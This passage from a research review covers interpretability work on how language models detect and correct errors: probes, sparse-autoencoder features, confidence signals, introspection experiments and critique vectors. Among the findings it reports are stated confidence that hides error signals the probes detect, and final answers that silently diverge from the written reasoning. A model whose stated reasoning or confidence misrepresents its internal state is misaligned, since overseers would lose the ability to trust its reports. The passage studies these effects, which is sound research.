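The choice of positions suggests why this worked so well. At the 1 of "16", the model is predicting the next digit, which should be 3. The added state therefore probably brought information about a 3 to the place where the text has a 6, so the consistency heads could detect a mismatch with the 6 in the final answer. If so, the intervention supplied a correct digit for the model's existing comparison rather than a new way of checking.

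Timing is probably only part of the explanation. Having the sum available early may help, but the model also has to use it. The intervention helped Llama much less than the other models. The probe also had moderate success in the middle layers of both Phi-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, even though Phi-3 was the best of the four at detecting matching errors and Qwen2.5-Math was the worst.

These models' verdicts depend on whether two numbers agree, so the models do more than recognise text that resembles what people correct. But the check is partial and shallow, because they don't compare the written sum with one they have computed. The study does not show how the models learned that a mismatch means an error, and they could have learned it from human corrections.

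The findings come from small models and sums of two single-digit numbers. The approximate method may also have missed parts of the circuits, and the researchers built the circuits only from pairs that the models had judged correctly. Perhaps most important, the models had to judge each sum immediately. A model that first writes out "5 + 8 = 13" puts the right number into the text, where even its earliest layers can use it. A shallow comparison might then be enough to catch the error.

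### Comparing an attempt with the target

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers trained with reinforcement learning to solve the CountDown puzzle. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model writes out one attempt after another, marking 40 − 14 − 20 as "not 28" and 40 × 14 / 20 as "this works". The errors are the model's own failed attempts, and the target it checks them against is in the prompt.

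The researchers looked for heads that attended strongly to the target when an attempt succeeded, and found 33 among the model's 576. On 300 puzzles that the model had solved, they switched these heads off whenever it was about to judge an attempt. The model almost always failed to accept its correct solution and kept searching. Switching off three of the heads, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect and also greatly reduced the activity in later feed-forward layers that promotes words such as "success".

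Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model seems to check solutions with similar parts. When Lee and colleagues showed it five worked examples and switched off its target-reading heads, it also failed to recognise correct solutions, at least at first. Switching off only the three heads had less effect than it did after training. This fits the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens checking that is already present.

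A larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was harder to disrupt. It often rejected a correct solution, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Lee and colleagues take this as a hint of a larger circuit. But they switched the heads off only when the model was about to give a verdict, so it could also have recovered by using the same heads once they were back on.

This check has a weakness much like the one in the apple problems. If the model miscalculated an attempt and happened to get 28, it would presumably accept the mistake because the result matches the target. Lee and colleagues limit their claim to checks against something in the text, and suggest that checks against general knowledge may involve other components.

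### A feature that responds to bugs

Code offers a test with more varied errors. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a feature for faulty code in Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a large set of directions called features:

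*hidden state ≈ constant + sum of (strength of each feature × its direction)*

Training penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. The autoencoder with the code-error feature had about a million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at a typical token. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder is trained without labels for right and wrong. Researchers work out what a feature represents afterwards, from the text that activates it.

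The code-error feature responded to a misspelled variable, "rihgt" instead of "right", in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in directions written in English. It also responded to errors unrelated to spelling, such as dividing by zero or calling a function to repeat a word −1 times. The feature is therefore unlikely to be simply matching a list of faulty strings.

Templeton and colleagues also changed the strength of the feature while the model continued a Python session:

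| Code in the session | Change to the feature | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| A correct function that adds 1 and 2 | Raised to three times its observed maximum | An error message |
| The same function with the misspelled variable | Set to −5 times its maximum | The result that the correct function would give |
| The misspelled function, followed by the prompt for a new line of code | Set to −5 times its maximum | The function again, without the bug |

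The feature can therefore change whether the model treats code as faulty. The researchers call the last result "delicate" because it depended on prompt details. All three settings are also far outside the normal range, and a feature's strength is never negative in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) described the original report's steering experiments as "qualitative".

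In these sessions, the feature may represent an expectation that the program will fail. Some of the text that activated it most strongly made the failure obvious, including a function named "thisFunctionCrashes". Records of programming sessions are also correction data, except that a computer reports the mistake instead of a person. A model could learn from them which code tends to precede an error message, or it could work out what the code does. The steering results fit both possibilities.

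It is also unclear how well the feature separates faulty code from correct code. Templeton and colleagues expect that many other features represent other kinds of error, so this one probably misses some errors. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that it also responds to many things besides errors, which would make it a poor error detector. The published examples can hide this problem because they show the text that activates a feature most strongly, and features tend to be less specific when weakly active.

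### Later searches for error signals

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how well such features predict errors. They studied a much smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, on short Python problems. They read its features just before it began to write, so they were forecasting errors rather than detecting them. The best feature for predicting wrong programs had an F1 score of 0.82, which combines the share of wrong programs it flagged with the share of flagged programs that were actually wrong.

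The feature's F1 of 0.82 overstates how well it detects errors. It caught 98.5% of the wrong programs, but about 30% of the programs it flagged were correct, and its AUROC was only about 0.6. If 70% of the programs were wrong, flagging every program would also give an F1 of 0.82.

Steering with another feature, which was more often active before correct programs, fixed 4% of the incorrect programs and broke 15% of the correct ones. When Tahimic and Cheng removed that feature's direction from the model, 84% of the correct programs failed, compared with 19% when they removed a control feature's direction. Without the first direction, however, the model tended to write only comments or nothing, so it may need that direction to write code rather than to judge whether code is correct.

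Reasoning models offer more direct evidence of a signal for errors already in the text. *Finding an error detection feature in DeepSeek R1* describes a weekend's research on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning. The researcher cut off the model's solutions to math problems about halfway through and changed the last number. Subtracting the average hidden state for the unchanged solutions from the average for the changed ones gave a direction at layer 20. Increasing activity along this direction made the model correct statements that were already right, and decreasing it made the model ignore mistakes, including the claim that Tokyo is the capital of France.

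The direction was already active at the wrong number, before the model could write "Wait". It sometimes responded to the model's own errors too, even when no correction followed. However, the researcher kept only the 44% of examples in which the changed number made a correction marker much more likely, so the direction may represent errors that tend to prompt a "Wait" better than errors in general. The researcher also did not measure how often the direction missed errors or responded to correct text.

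The selection problem is greater when researchers choose features by the words they are active around. AIRI, a research institute, extracted about 65,000 features from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and looked for those active around words such as "wait" and "maybe". Some of these features were associated with self-correction, but a feature found this way could reflect hesitation without any error.

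Ward, Lin and colleagues found evidence that part of this mechanism exists before a model learns to reason at length. They used a base model's hidden states to compute a direction for backtracking. Adding this direction made the related reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model. Training for reasoning may therefore have taught the model to respond to a signal already present in the base model, although the backtracking does not prove that the signal concerns errors.

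*Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts at the same problems. It finds that the outputs of some attention heads shift enough during wrong attempts to identify those attempts. Each attempt is labeled right or wrong only by its final answer, so the shift does not necessarily mark the step where the mistake occurred.

Researchers can now look for error features in much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced sparse autoencoders for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, and Anthropic used autoencoder features when it assessed the safety of Claude Opus 4.6. A feature that responded to "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" but not to the same text with 13 in both places would be much better evidence of real checking than one that responds to contradictions visible in the text.

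## The evaluation a model forms after answering

The small models in the apple problems caught errors by comparing two numbers in the text. Trivia questions rarely contain anything to compare. If a model answers that a hare's nest is called a "burrow" (the right word is "form"), nothing in the question contradicts it. Yet models sometimes reject such answers without writing any reasoning. Research on human decisions explains what this requires, and two Google DeepMind papers from 2026 looked for it in language models.

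### Why a choice cannot overrule itself

People often notice a mistake as soon as they have made it, even when nobody tells them. To explain how, Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, modelled someone who has to say whether a pattern is moving left or right. Her brain forms a noisy reading, *x*, which varies around +1 when the pattern moves right and around −1 when it moves left. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and both directions are equally likely, then:

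*probability that the pattern is moving right = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))*

Suppose her reading is −0.3. The formula gives a probability of 0.35 for "right", so she answers "left" with a confidence of 0.65. Because she always picks the more probable side, her confidence in her choice can never fall below 0.5, so she can be unsure but cannot conclude that she was wrong. Fleming and Daw call this first-order confidence, because both her choice and her confidence come from the same signal.

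That changes if she receives more evidence after answering. A second, independent reading of +1.0 brings the total to 0.7 and the probability of "right" to 0.80. Her confidence in "left" is now 0.20, so she has detected a mistake.

In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the part of the brain that rates a choice has its own reading of the evidence and no direct access to the reading behind the choice, so it has to judge the choice much as it would judge another person's. Suppose the choice is "left" and the rater's reading is +1.0, which favors "right". On that reading alone, "left" has a 12% chance of being correct. But the choice is also evidence, since choices are usually correct. If the noise in the two readings is unrelated, taking the choice into account raises the chance to 42%. The more noise the two readings share, the fewer errors the rater can detect, and if the readings are identical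 it detects none.

In a language model, the natural first-order signal is the probability of the answer's tokens, and a low probability can indicate an error. If a model relied on that signal alone, its verdicts on its own answers would follow the token probabilities. Researchers can test whether they do.

A model can evaluate its answer separately without drawing on extra knowledge. In the earlier example, you may recognise that "burrow" is wrong without being able to recall "form". Kumaran and colleagues suggest that an answer's probability reflects how strongly the model associates it with the subject, whether or not it is correct, while the model later evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

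### Confidence at the first token after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), the earlier of the two DeepMind papers, examines when a model works out how confident it is. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then showed it each question with its answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

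In this prompt, a line break comes after the answer and before the request for a rating, so the hidden state there cannot depend on the request. If that state influences the rating, the model must have begun to evaluate its answer before the request.

Several interventions suggest that the model had evaluated its answer before it gave the rating. Steering its internal state at the line break towards high or low confidence moved the rating in the same direction, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

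The researchers also hid the answer by replacing its tokens with averages, which reduced high confidence ratings to the lowest level. Restoring the line break's original state in layer 25 recovered only about 24% of the lost confidence, but restoring the next token's state recovered none, so the line break has a specific role.

The researchers tested whether the state at the line break carries information about confidence itself or only describes the answer, leaving later layers to judge it. They copied the state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the text were unchanged. Copying between two questions with high ratings had no comparable effect, so the state must carry information about confidence itself.

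To trace where the rating comes from, the researchers used a short prompt and blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens in between. The researchers conclude that the model mainly retrieves a stored evaluation, though other routes may contribute.

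This evaluation differs from the answer's probability. Six measures based on the token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the state at the line break explained a further 38%. Interventions at the position that produces the answer's first token did not affect stated confidence.

However, stated confidence, though richer, was less accurate than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of the additional 38% may therefore reflect bias. According to the paper, people tend to become too confident in an option once they have chosen it, and language models show a similar tendency.

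The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Magistral Small reasons at length before answering. Copying its state at the line break also shifted the rating, but replacing that state with an average did not, probably because the written reasoning contained much of the same information.

### Which wrong answers Gemma flagged

In the second DeepMind paper, the source of the trivia figures earlier in this report, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the same signal is involved in error detection. They showed Gemma its answers to 7,227 questions and asked it to reply "Y" or "N" to whether each was correct. They then asked what it believed the correct answer was.

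Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. To learn why it flagged some errors and missed others, the researchers tested what predicted its verdicts on the wrong answers alone.

| What the prediction uses | AUROC for which wrong answers Gemma flagged |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.481 |
| Stated confidence | 0.737 |
| Hidden state at the line break (layer 30) | 0.958 |

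(The paper's appendix gives 0.530 and 0.703 for the first two, which leaves the order unchanged.)

The first row is the strongest evidence against a first-order account. Among wrong answers, the token probabilities predicted which ones Gemma would reject no better than chance, so the verdict must depend on something else.

The 0.958 measures how well the hidden state predicts Gemma's verdict, which was wrong for 68% of these answers. Across all the questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The probe shows that Gemma had largely formed its verdict before it was asked to verify the answer, including when that verdict would endorse an error.

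The stored signal seems to reflect the particular answer as well as how much Gemma knows about the question. To measure that knowledge, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and calculated the share that were right. The direction in the hidden states that predicted this share was almost at right angles to the one that predicted the verdict. Even after the researchers controlled for this share, the stored signal helped to predict which answers Gemma would change.

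Gemma's verdict on an answer affected whether it then changed that answer. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged as wrong and 27% of those it had judged correct, and its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

Predicting whether a change would succeed was much harder. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a combination of token probabilities, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict had an AUROC of 0.475. The stored signal reached 0.614, so it ranked a successful correction above a failed one in about six of ten pairs. The paper concludes that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to correct its answer, but for trivia this result supports only a weak version of that claim.

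The forecast worked better on another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It reached 0.862 on a subset of the examples where Gemma often revised its answer. But this kind of repair is quite different from finding a forgotten name, because a model that rejects one of the three labels has only two left to choose from.

### Restoring and removing the stored signal

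To test whether the signal affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues again replaced the answer's tokens with averages. Gemma's sensitivity to errors fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means the model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time.

| Position restored | Most effective layer | Share of the lost sensitivity recovered |
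|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | About 100% |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | About 74% |
| Last token of the request to verify | 35 | About 107% |

The order of the layers suggests that the evaluation begins at the answer, continues at the line break and reaches the end of the prompt in time for the verdict. (The 107% means that Gemma did slightly better than in the undisturbed run.)

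The state at the line break is therefore enough to restore most of the ability, but the model doesn't need it. Replacing only that state with an average, while leaving the answer intact, barely changed sensitivity. Replacing only the state at the answer's last token reduced sensitivity to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, sensitivity was 0.82 with the answer token's state replaced and 0.31 with both replaced. The two positions seem to hold overlapping information. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

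These experiments leave some doubt about whether the restored state contains a verdict on the answer or a summary of the answer that later layers then judge. For ratings, the confidence study found good evidence against the summary explanation by copying states between questions. The error-detection study restored and removed states but did not copy them between questions, so its evidence for a stored verdict is less direct.

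### Answers that Gemma had not given

If the evaluation measures how well an answer fits a question, it should also work on answers the model did not write. The researchers took 1,929 of the questions and had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each.

| Wrong answer | Share that Gemma endorsed |
|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% |
| Plausible substitute | 31% |
| Clearly wrong substitute on the same topic | 11% |
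| Unrelated substitute | 2% |

Gemma still judged at least 97% of right answers correct throughout, so it had not simply become more likely to reject answers. A probe trained on Gemma's own answers also predicted Gemma's verdicts on the clearly wrong substitutes, with an AUROC of 0.84. At least part of the evaluation therefore doesn't depend on Gemma having produced the answer.

The difference between 59% and 31% is more simply explained by the choice of questions than by Gemma favouring its own work. Its own wrong answers come only from questions it got wrong, while the substitutes cover all the questions, most of which it could answer. After rejecting a substitute, Gemma gave the right answer 83% to 89% of the time, so the substitutes mostly tested facts it already knew. As noted earlier, the prompt also stopped calling the answer Gemma's own.

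### A learned pattern or a check

A separate evaluation could work in either of the ways the two accounts describe, or in a third way. Gemma might retrieve "form" and detect that it differs from "burrow", which would be a check against its own answer. It might instead have learned the pattern that people often confuse the homes of hares and rabbits and correct each other about them. Or it might associate "burrow" with rabbits, without retrieving "form" or relying on any correction. All three would produce a signal after the answer that differs from the token probabilities, and all three could explain the patching results.

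The earlier control for words and lengths rules out only crude patterns, because even without relying on particular words, a model could learn which kinds of confusion people correct.

Testing the probe on a different task doesn't settle the question either. A probe trained on the sentence task predicted Gemma's trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on the sentence task. The two tasks may share a general signal for "incorrect", but that would be little evidence of how the model arrives at it.

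A better test would use questions that the model answers reliably and compare mistakes that people often correct, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, with equally plausible mistakes that people seldom discuss. The signal should be stronger for the often-corrected mistakes if the pattern account is right, and about equal for both if the checking account is right. Researchers could also look for the signal in models trained on invented facts, like those of Davidson and colleagues, because nobody has corrected mistakes about those facts.

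### Words put into a model's mouth

A model could also evaluate its output by comparing it with what it had been about to write. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025.

In one experiment, Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Models typically called it an accident.

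He then repeated the test, this time adding a vector for the concept of bread to the model's hidden states before the inserted word. He computed the vector by taking the model's hidden state when someone asked it about bread and subtracting the average hidden state for other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and in some cases it said the word had been intentional and invented a reason for it.

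Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, each with the matching concept, a random concept or no concept added. Adding the matching concept made models disown the inserted word less often, with the largest reduction in Opus 4 and 4.1. It worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Adding it only after the inserted word, while the model processed the question about its intentions, had no similar effect.

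The text was the same with and without the planted concept, so the change in the model's verdict must come from the altered hidden states, not from the model rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. Lindsey interprets this as the model comparing the word in the text with its earlier prediction of the next word, a kind of stored intention.

This sort of check would catch a word that someone else inserted, or an unlikely word that the model picked through random sampling. It would miss most of a model's own errors. If a model predicts "5 + 8 = 16" and writes it, the output matches the prediction, so the check would not flag the error. First-order confidence has the same limit, because in both cases the same prediction produces the answer and is used to judge it. A model that can identify inserted words may therefore be no better at detecting its own mistakes.

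### What the model compares the words with

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied the comparison more closely in Llama 3.1 70B. They paired open requests, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as one to describe haggis. The model answered and then reported whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

When the researchers gave the model the open request and started its answer with "Haggis is", it usually noticed that the opening had been inserted. They then replaced the information that later tokens could read from the open request with the corresponding information from the haggis request. In the five topics where the model had reliably noticed inserted openings, it had put the probability of an insertion between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, this probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

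The reverse also worked. After the model freely chose a food to write about, the researchers swapped in the information from the haggis request, and the model wrongly reported that someone else had started its answer. The swap produced this false report in all eight topics they tried, although in some it depended on when they made the swap.

The swap worked even after the model had finished answering, just before it assessed whether the opening was its own. The model must therefore make at least part of the comparison when asked. In the DeepMind studies, by contrast, the evaluation was present before anyone asked for it.

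G. and Lindsey also tested whether the model relies on surprise, meaning how improbable it had predicted each token to be. When they added only the part of the swap that lay along the directions for surprise and uncertainty, the verdict did not change. Adding the rest reproduced the full effect.

They interpret the swapped information as the model's stored intention. But they replaced what the model had stored about the whole request, so it might instead have detected that an answer about pizza does not fit a request about haggis. Such a judgement of fit, much like the one in the DeepMind studies, would not require a stored intention.

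A model can also detect inserted text from the text itself. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that went against its usual preferences, and never disowned its own text. Differences in style and formatting accounted for much of this ability. These differences cannot explain Lindsey's result, since the inserted word was the same with and without the planted concept. But they make it risky to treat every disowned passage as evidence that a model remembers its intentions.

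### Replications and a challenge

Most follow-up work concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he planted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings and made no false reports when he had planted nothing.

Other researchers have found similar abilities in models with public weights. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-32B and two larger models can detect concepts planted earlier in a conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates with no false alarms, and traces the ability to training after pretraining. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that models could often tell that something was unusual without being able to identify the concept.

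This fits a simpler explanation, that the models may only be detecting that something in their internal state is odd. In Lindsey's experiment, a planted concept always makes that state unusual, so a model could succeed this way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation by adding a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but the researchers planted nothing. Four open models often reported a planted concept anyway, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude models because outsiders cannot access their hidden states.

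Singh and colleagues also use a stricter definition of "second-order" than the DeepMind papers do. They require a model to represent something about its own processing, for example that it produced an answer by guessing. A signal that varies with the quality of the answer is not enough. The signal after Gemma's answers may therefore not count as introspection, since it could be a judgement about hares and burrows rather than about Gemma. A judgement about hares is enough for error detection, provided that it can conflict with Gemma's answer.

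## Whether error signals during reasoning lead to correction

Gemma's stored evaluation is of a trivia answer it has already finished. In a long solution, a model that detects an error halfway through can still correct it, and reasoning models seem to do this when they write "Wait". Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether internal error signals lead to correction. One found a signal in wrong solutions but could not use it to improve the answers. The other found that models silently recover from mistakes in their reasoning, and that steering can make this happen more often. Much of the disagreement comes from the different kinds of error the papers tested.

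### Predicting which solutions fail

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models solve competition mathematics problems in numbered steps. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each of 100 solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer was right, and tested it on 200 other problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B.

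Stated confidence was much less informative. On a scale from 1 to 5, it averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B had to calculate how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. It multiplied the daily total of 260 litres by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence at 5, while the probe estimated the probability of an error at 0.93.

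The paper also reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure comes from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, cross-validation gave 0.92, but the AUROC fell to 0.72 on new problems. The 72-billion-parameter model also solved only 33% of the problems, fewer than the 3-billion-parameter model, so the length limit may have cut off many of its solutions, and a probe can easily recognise an unfinished solution.

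The probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step alone. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model "knows" at this point whether its reasoning will succeed. But a signal that comes before any error predicts failure rather than detecting a mistake. Some first steps may already contain the mistake, since the researchers labelled only final answers. Reading the whole solution raised the AUROC only to 0.80 on the 89 solutions in this comparison. If the probe were mainly detecting errors as they occurred, the later steps should have helped more. Qwen2.5-7B provides better evidence of detection, because the gap between the probe's average scores for wrong and right solutions grew from 0.11 at the first step to 0.38 at later steps.

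A classifier that used only the words of the first step reached 0.59, which the researchers take as evidence that the model conceals what it knows. But the hidden state also reflects the problem, which the word classifier did not receive, so the probe could do better just by detecting hard problems.

To control for difficulty, the researchers sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions scored higher on average in four models, so the probe detects more than difficulty. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap was 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUROC would be about 0.65, far below the 0.95 for solutions to different problems. The researchers found no such gap in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions.

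### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve answers. The table shows accuracy with and without each intervention. The baselines differ because the experiments used different sets of problems.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the error direction from the hidden states | 53% → 55% | 60% → 61% |
| Choosing one of 12 solutions by probe instead of at random | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
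| Asking for a revision only when the answer was wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Replacing hidden states with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |

The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because each could have found no effect even if the signal influences correction.

When choosing among 3, 8 or 12 solutions, the probe ranged from 2 points worse than random choice to 6 points better. There was usually a right answer to choose, since 88% to 91% of the problems had at least one among the 12 solutions. A probe that mostly detects how hard a problem is would choose this poorly, because all 12 solutions are to the same problem. But Orgad and colleagues' probe, which read the hidden state at the answer, did choose well among answers to the same question.

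The revision experiment is better evidence about repair than about detection. The models received the request in the table only for solutions that were actually wrong, as if a perfect detector had selected them. Accuracy still rose by just one point, a net gain of about one in 40 wrong solutions for the smaller model and one in 30 for the larger. No error signal could have raised accuracy much more with that prompt.

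Steering used this formula:

*new state = old state − α × (part of the old state along the error direction)*

Setting α to 1 removes the signal. Setting it to 8, the highest value, reverses the signal and makes it seven times as strong. If the signal prompts corrections, removing it should make them less likely. A better test would strengthen the signal after a mistake and check whether the model goes back to correct it.

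The timing of steering may also matter. Yuan and colleagues applied the same change throughout the solution. *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* reports better results from changing the outputs of attention heads only when they drift towards patterns typical of wrong solutions. Steering can also target the model's choice of strategy. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that, for one model, this repaired 33%, 6% and 12% of wrong solutions on three datasets, compared with 14%, 1% and 3% for prompting the model to reflect.

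Replacing a whole hidden state changes too much to test the error signal alone. The state also contains information about the numbers so far, the current step and the wording of the sentence, and swapping in a state from another solution changes all of these. Mixing the two states in equal parts reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 0%, which shows that the model cannot continue from mismatched states. In the same experiment, subtracting only the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 15 problems, in which case the model solved two more.

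### Silent recovery from an injected error

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before giving a separate final answer. The researchers had GPT-5 write the opening of the reasoning with one arithmetic error, then let the model being studied continue from there.

In one school mathematics problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The injected opening contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output continued from that error and concluded in its reasoning that Janet earns $20. Its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves 9 eggs, and gave the correct amount of $18 without mentioning that its reasoning had reached a different result.

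This happened in 55% to 77% of the school problems for three models of this type, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They corrected the error openly in less than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 43% of the errors in its reasoning and silently corrected another 20%.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the silent recoveries. The problems are public, but when Phan and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite them with new names and numbers, the three models still recovered silently in 69% to 72% of cases.

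The models might also have recovered by ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem again. To test this, the researchers hid the question, leaving only the reasoning to work from. The three models still recovered in 41% to 67% of cases. When they instead made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", the models recovered in 32% to 63% of cases.

These controls show that the models could recover while using the faulty reasoning, but not that they detected the error. With the question hidden, the models could still read in the reasoning that Janet eats 3 eggs and bakes with 4. A model that repeats the steps in its final answer can write 7 after "3 + 4 =" simply because that is the right sum. This explanation also fits another variant, in which the researchers ended the reasoning right after the injected error. All four models still answered 67% to 81% of the problems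 correctly, so they can solve most of them while writing the answer.

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a direction in the hidden states that they call the critique vector. They computed it from 1,000 school problems that a model had answered correctly twice, once after sound reasoning and once after reasoning with an injected error. For each run, they averaged the hidden states at one layer over all the tokens of the final answer. Then they took the difference:

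*critique vector = average over problems of (state after faulty reasoning − state after sound reasoning)*

To interpret the vector, they converted it into scores for words, the same way the model converts its last hidden state. The highest-scoring words for Qwen3-4B included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". Those for the 32-billion-parameter model included "Wait", "however" and several Chinese words for "but".

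The two sets of runs differ in more than whether the model recovered. In one set, the final answer contradicts the reasoning before it, so the vector could represent the contradiction or just the presence of faulty reasoning. To check this, the researchers trained a probe on the same two sets and applied it to runs in which the model had not recovered. The probe classified 64% to 68% of these as recoveries. They point out that this is close to chance and far below the rate of at least 98.6% for actual recoveries. But a probe that responded only to recovery should have classified almost none of them as recoveries, so this one seems to respond partly to the faulty reasoning.

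A new probe trained to separate recoveries from failures after injected errors reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on school problems. This is better evidence that the hidden states reflect recovery. However, the averages include tokens that come after the model has written the corrected sum, so the difference in hidden states may result from the recovery rather than cause it.

The researchers tested the cause more directly by steering the models. They added the critique vector to the hidden states while the models looked for the first mistake in solutions written by people or other models. Some solutions had no mistakes.

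| Test set | Change in accuracy, vector added | Change in accuracy, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (mathematics) | +1.8 to +2.5 points | −1.5 to −4.2 points |
| BIG-Bench Mistake (logic and other reasoning) | +1.3 to +7.3 points | −1.7 to −5.1 points |

These are overall accuracies, so they count false alarms on correct solutions as errors. Qwen3-4B became slightly worse at accepting correct solutions, but its overall accuracy still rose. Adding the model's input vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The critique vector therefore has a modest effect on error detection in these models.

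The steering vector had a larger effect on recovery from injected errors. On the school problems, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer in 77% of cases without steering, almost 90% with the vector added and just over 50% with it subtracted.

On ordinary problems with no injected errors, the results were mixed. Adding the vector improved accuracy in 7 of 16 combinations of model and test set, left it unchanged in 7 and slightly lowered it in 2. (One of the largest gains was Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.7% to 62.9% on school problems. But elsewhere the paper reports that this model solves 96% of the same kind of problem without steering, so something about the set-up must have lowered the baseline.)

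### When the faulty reasoning is the model's own

Phan and colleagues also counted silent recoveries in ordinary runs, where any mistake in the reasoning was the model's own. At most 1.9% of all runs contained a silent recovery, partly because the models seldom reached a wrong answer in their reasoning. The last column of this table therefore counts only runs in which they did.

| Model, on school problems | Silent recovery from an injected error | Silent recovery from own faulty reasoning, share of all runs | The same, share of runs with faulty reasoning |
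|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 0.2% | about 5% |
| R1-type, 8 billion parameters | 55.1% | 1.9% | about 11% |
| R1-type, 14 billion parameters | 77.4% | 0.5% | about 7% |
| R1-type, 32 billion parameters | 74.0% | 0.5% | about 9% |

On the harder MATH-500 problems, the models recovered from their own faulty reasoning in 0% to 9% of cases. Tsui's small models corrected a similar share of natural errors, 4% to 11%.

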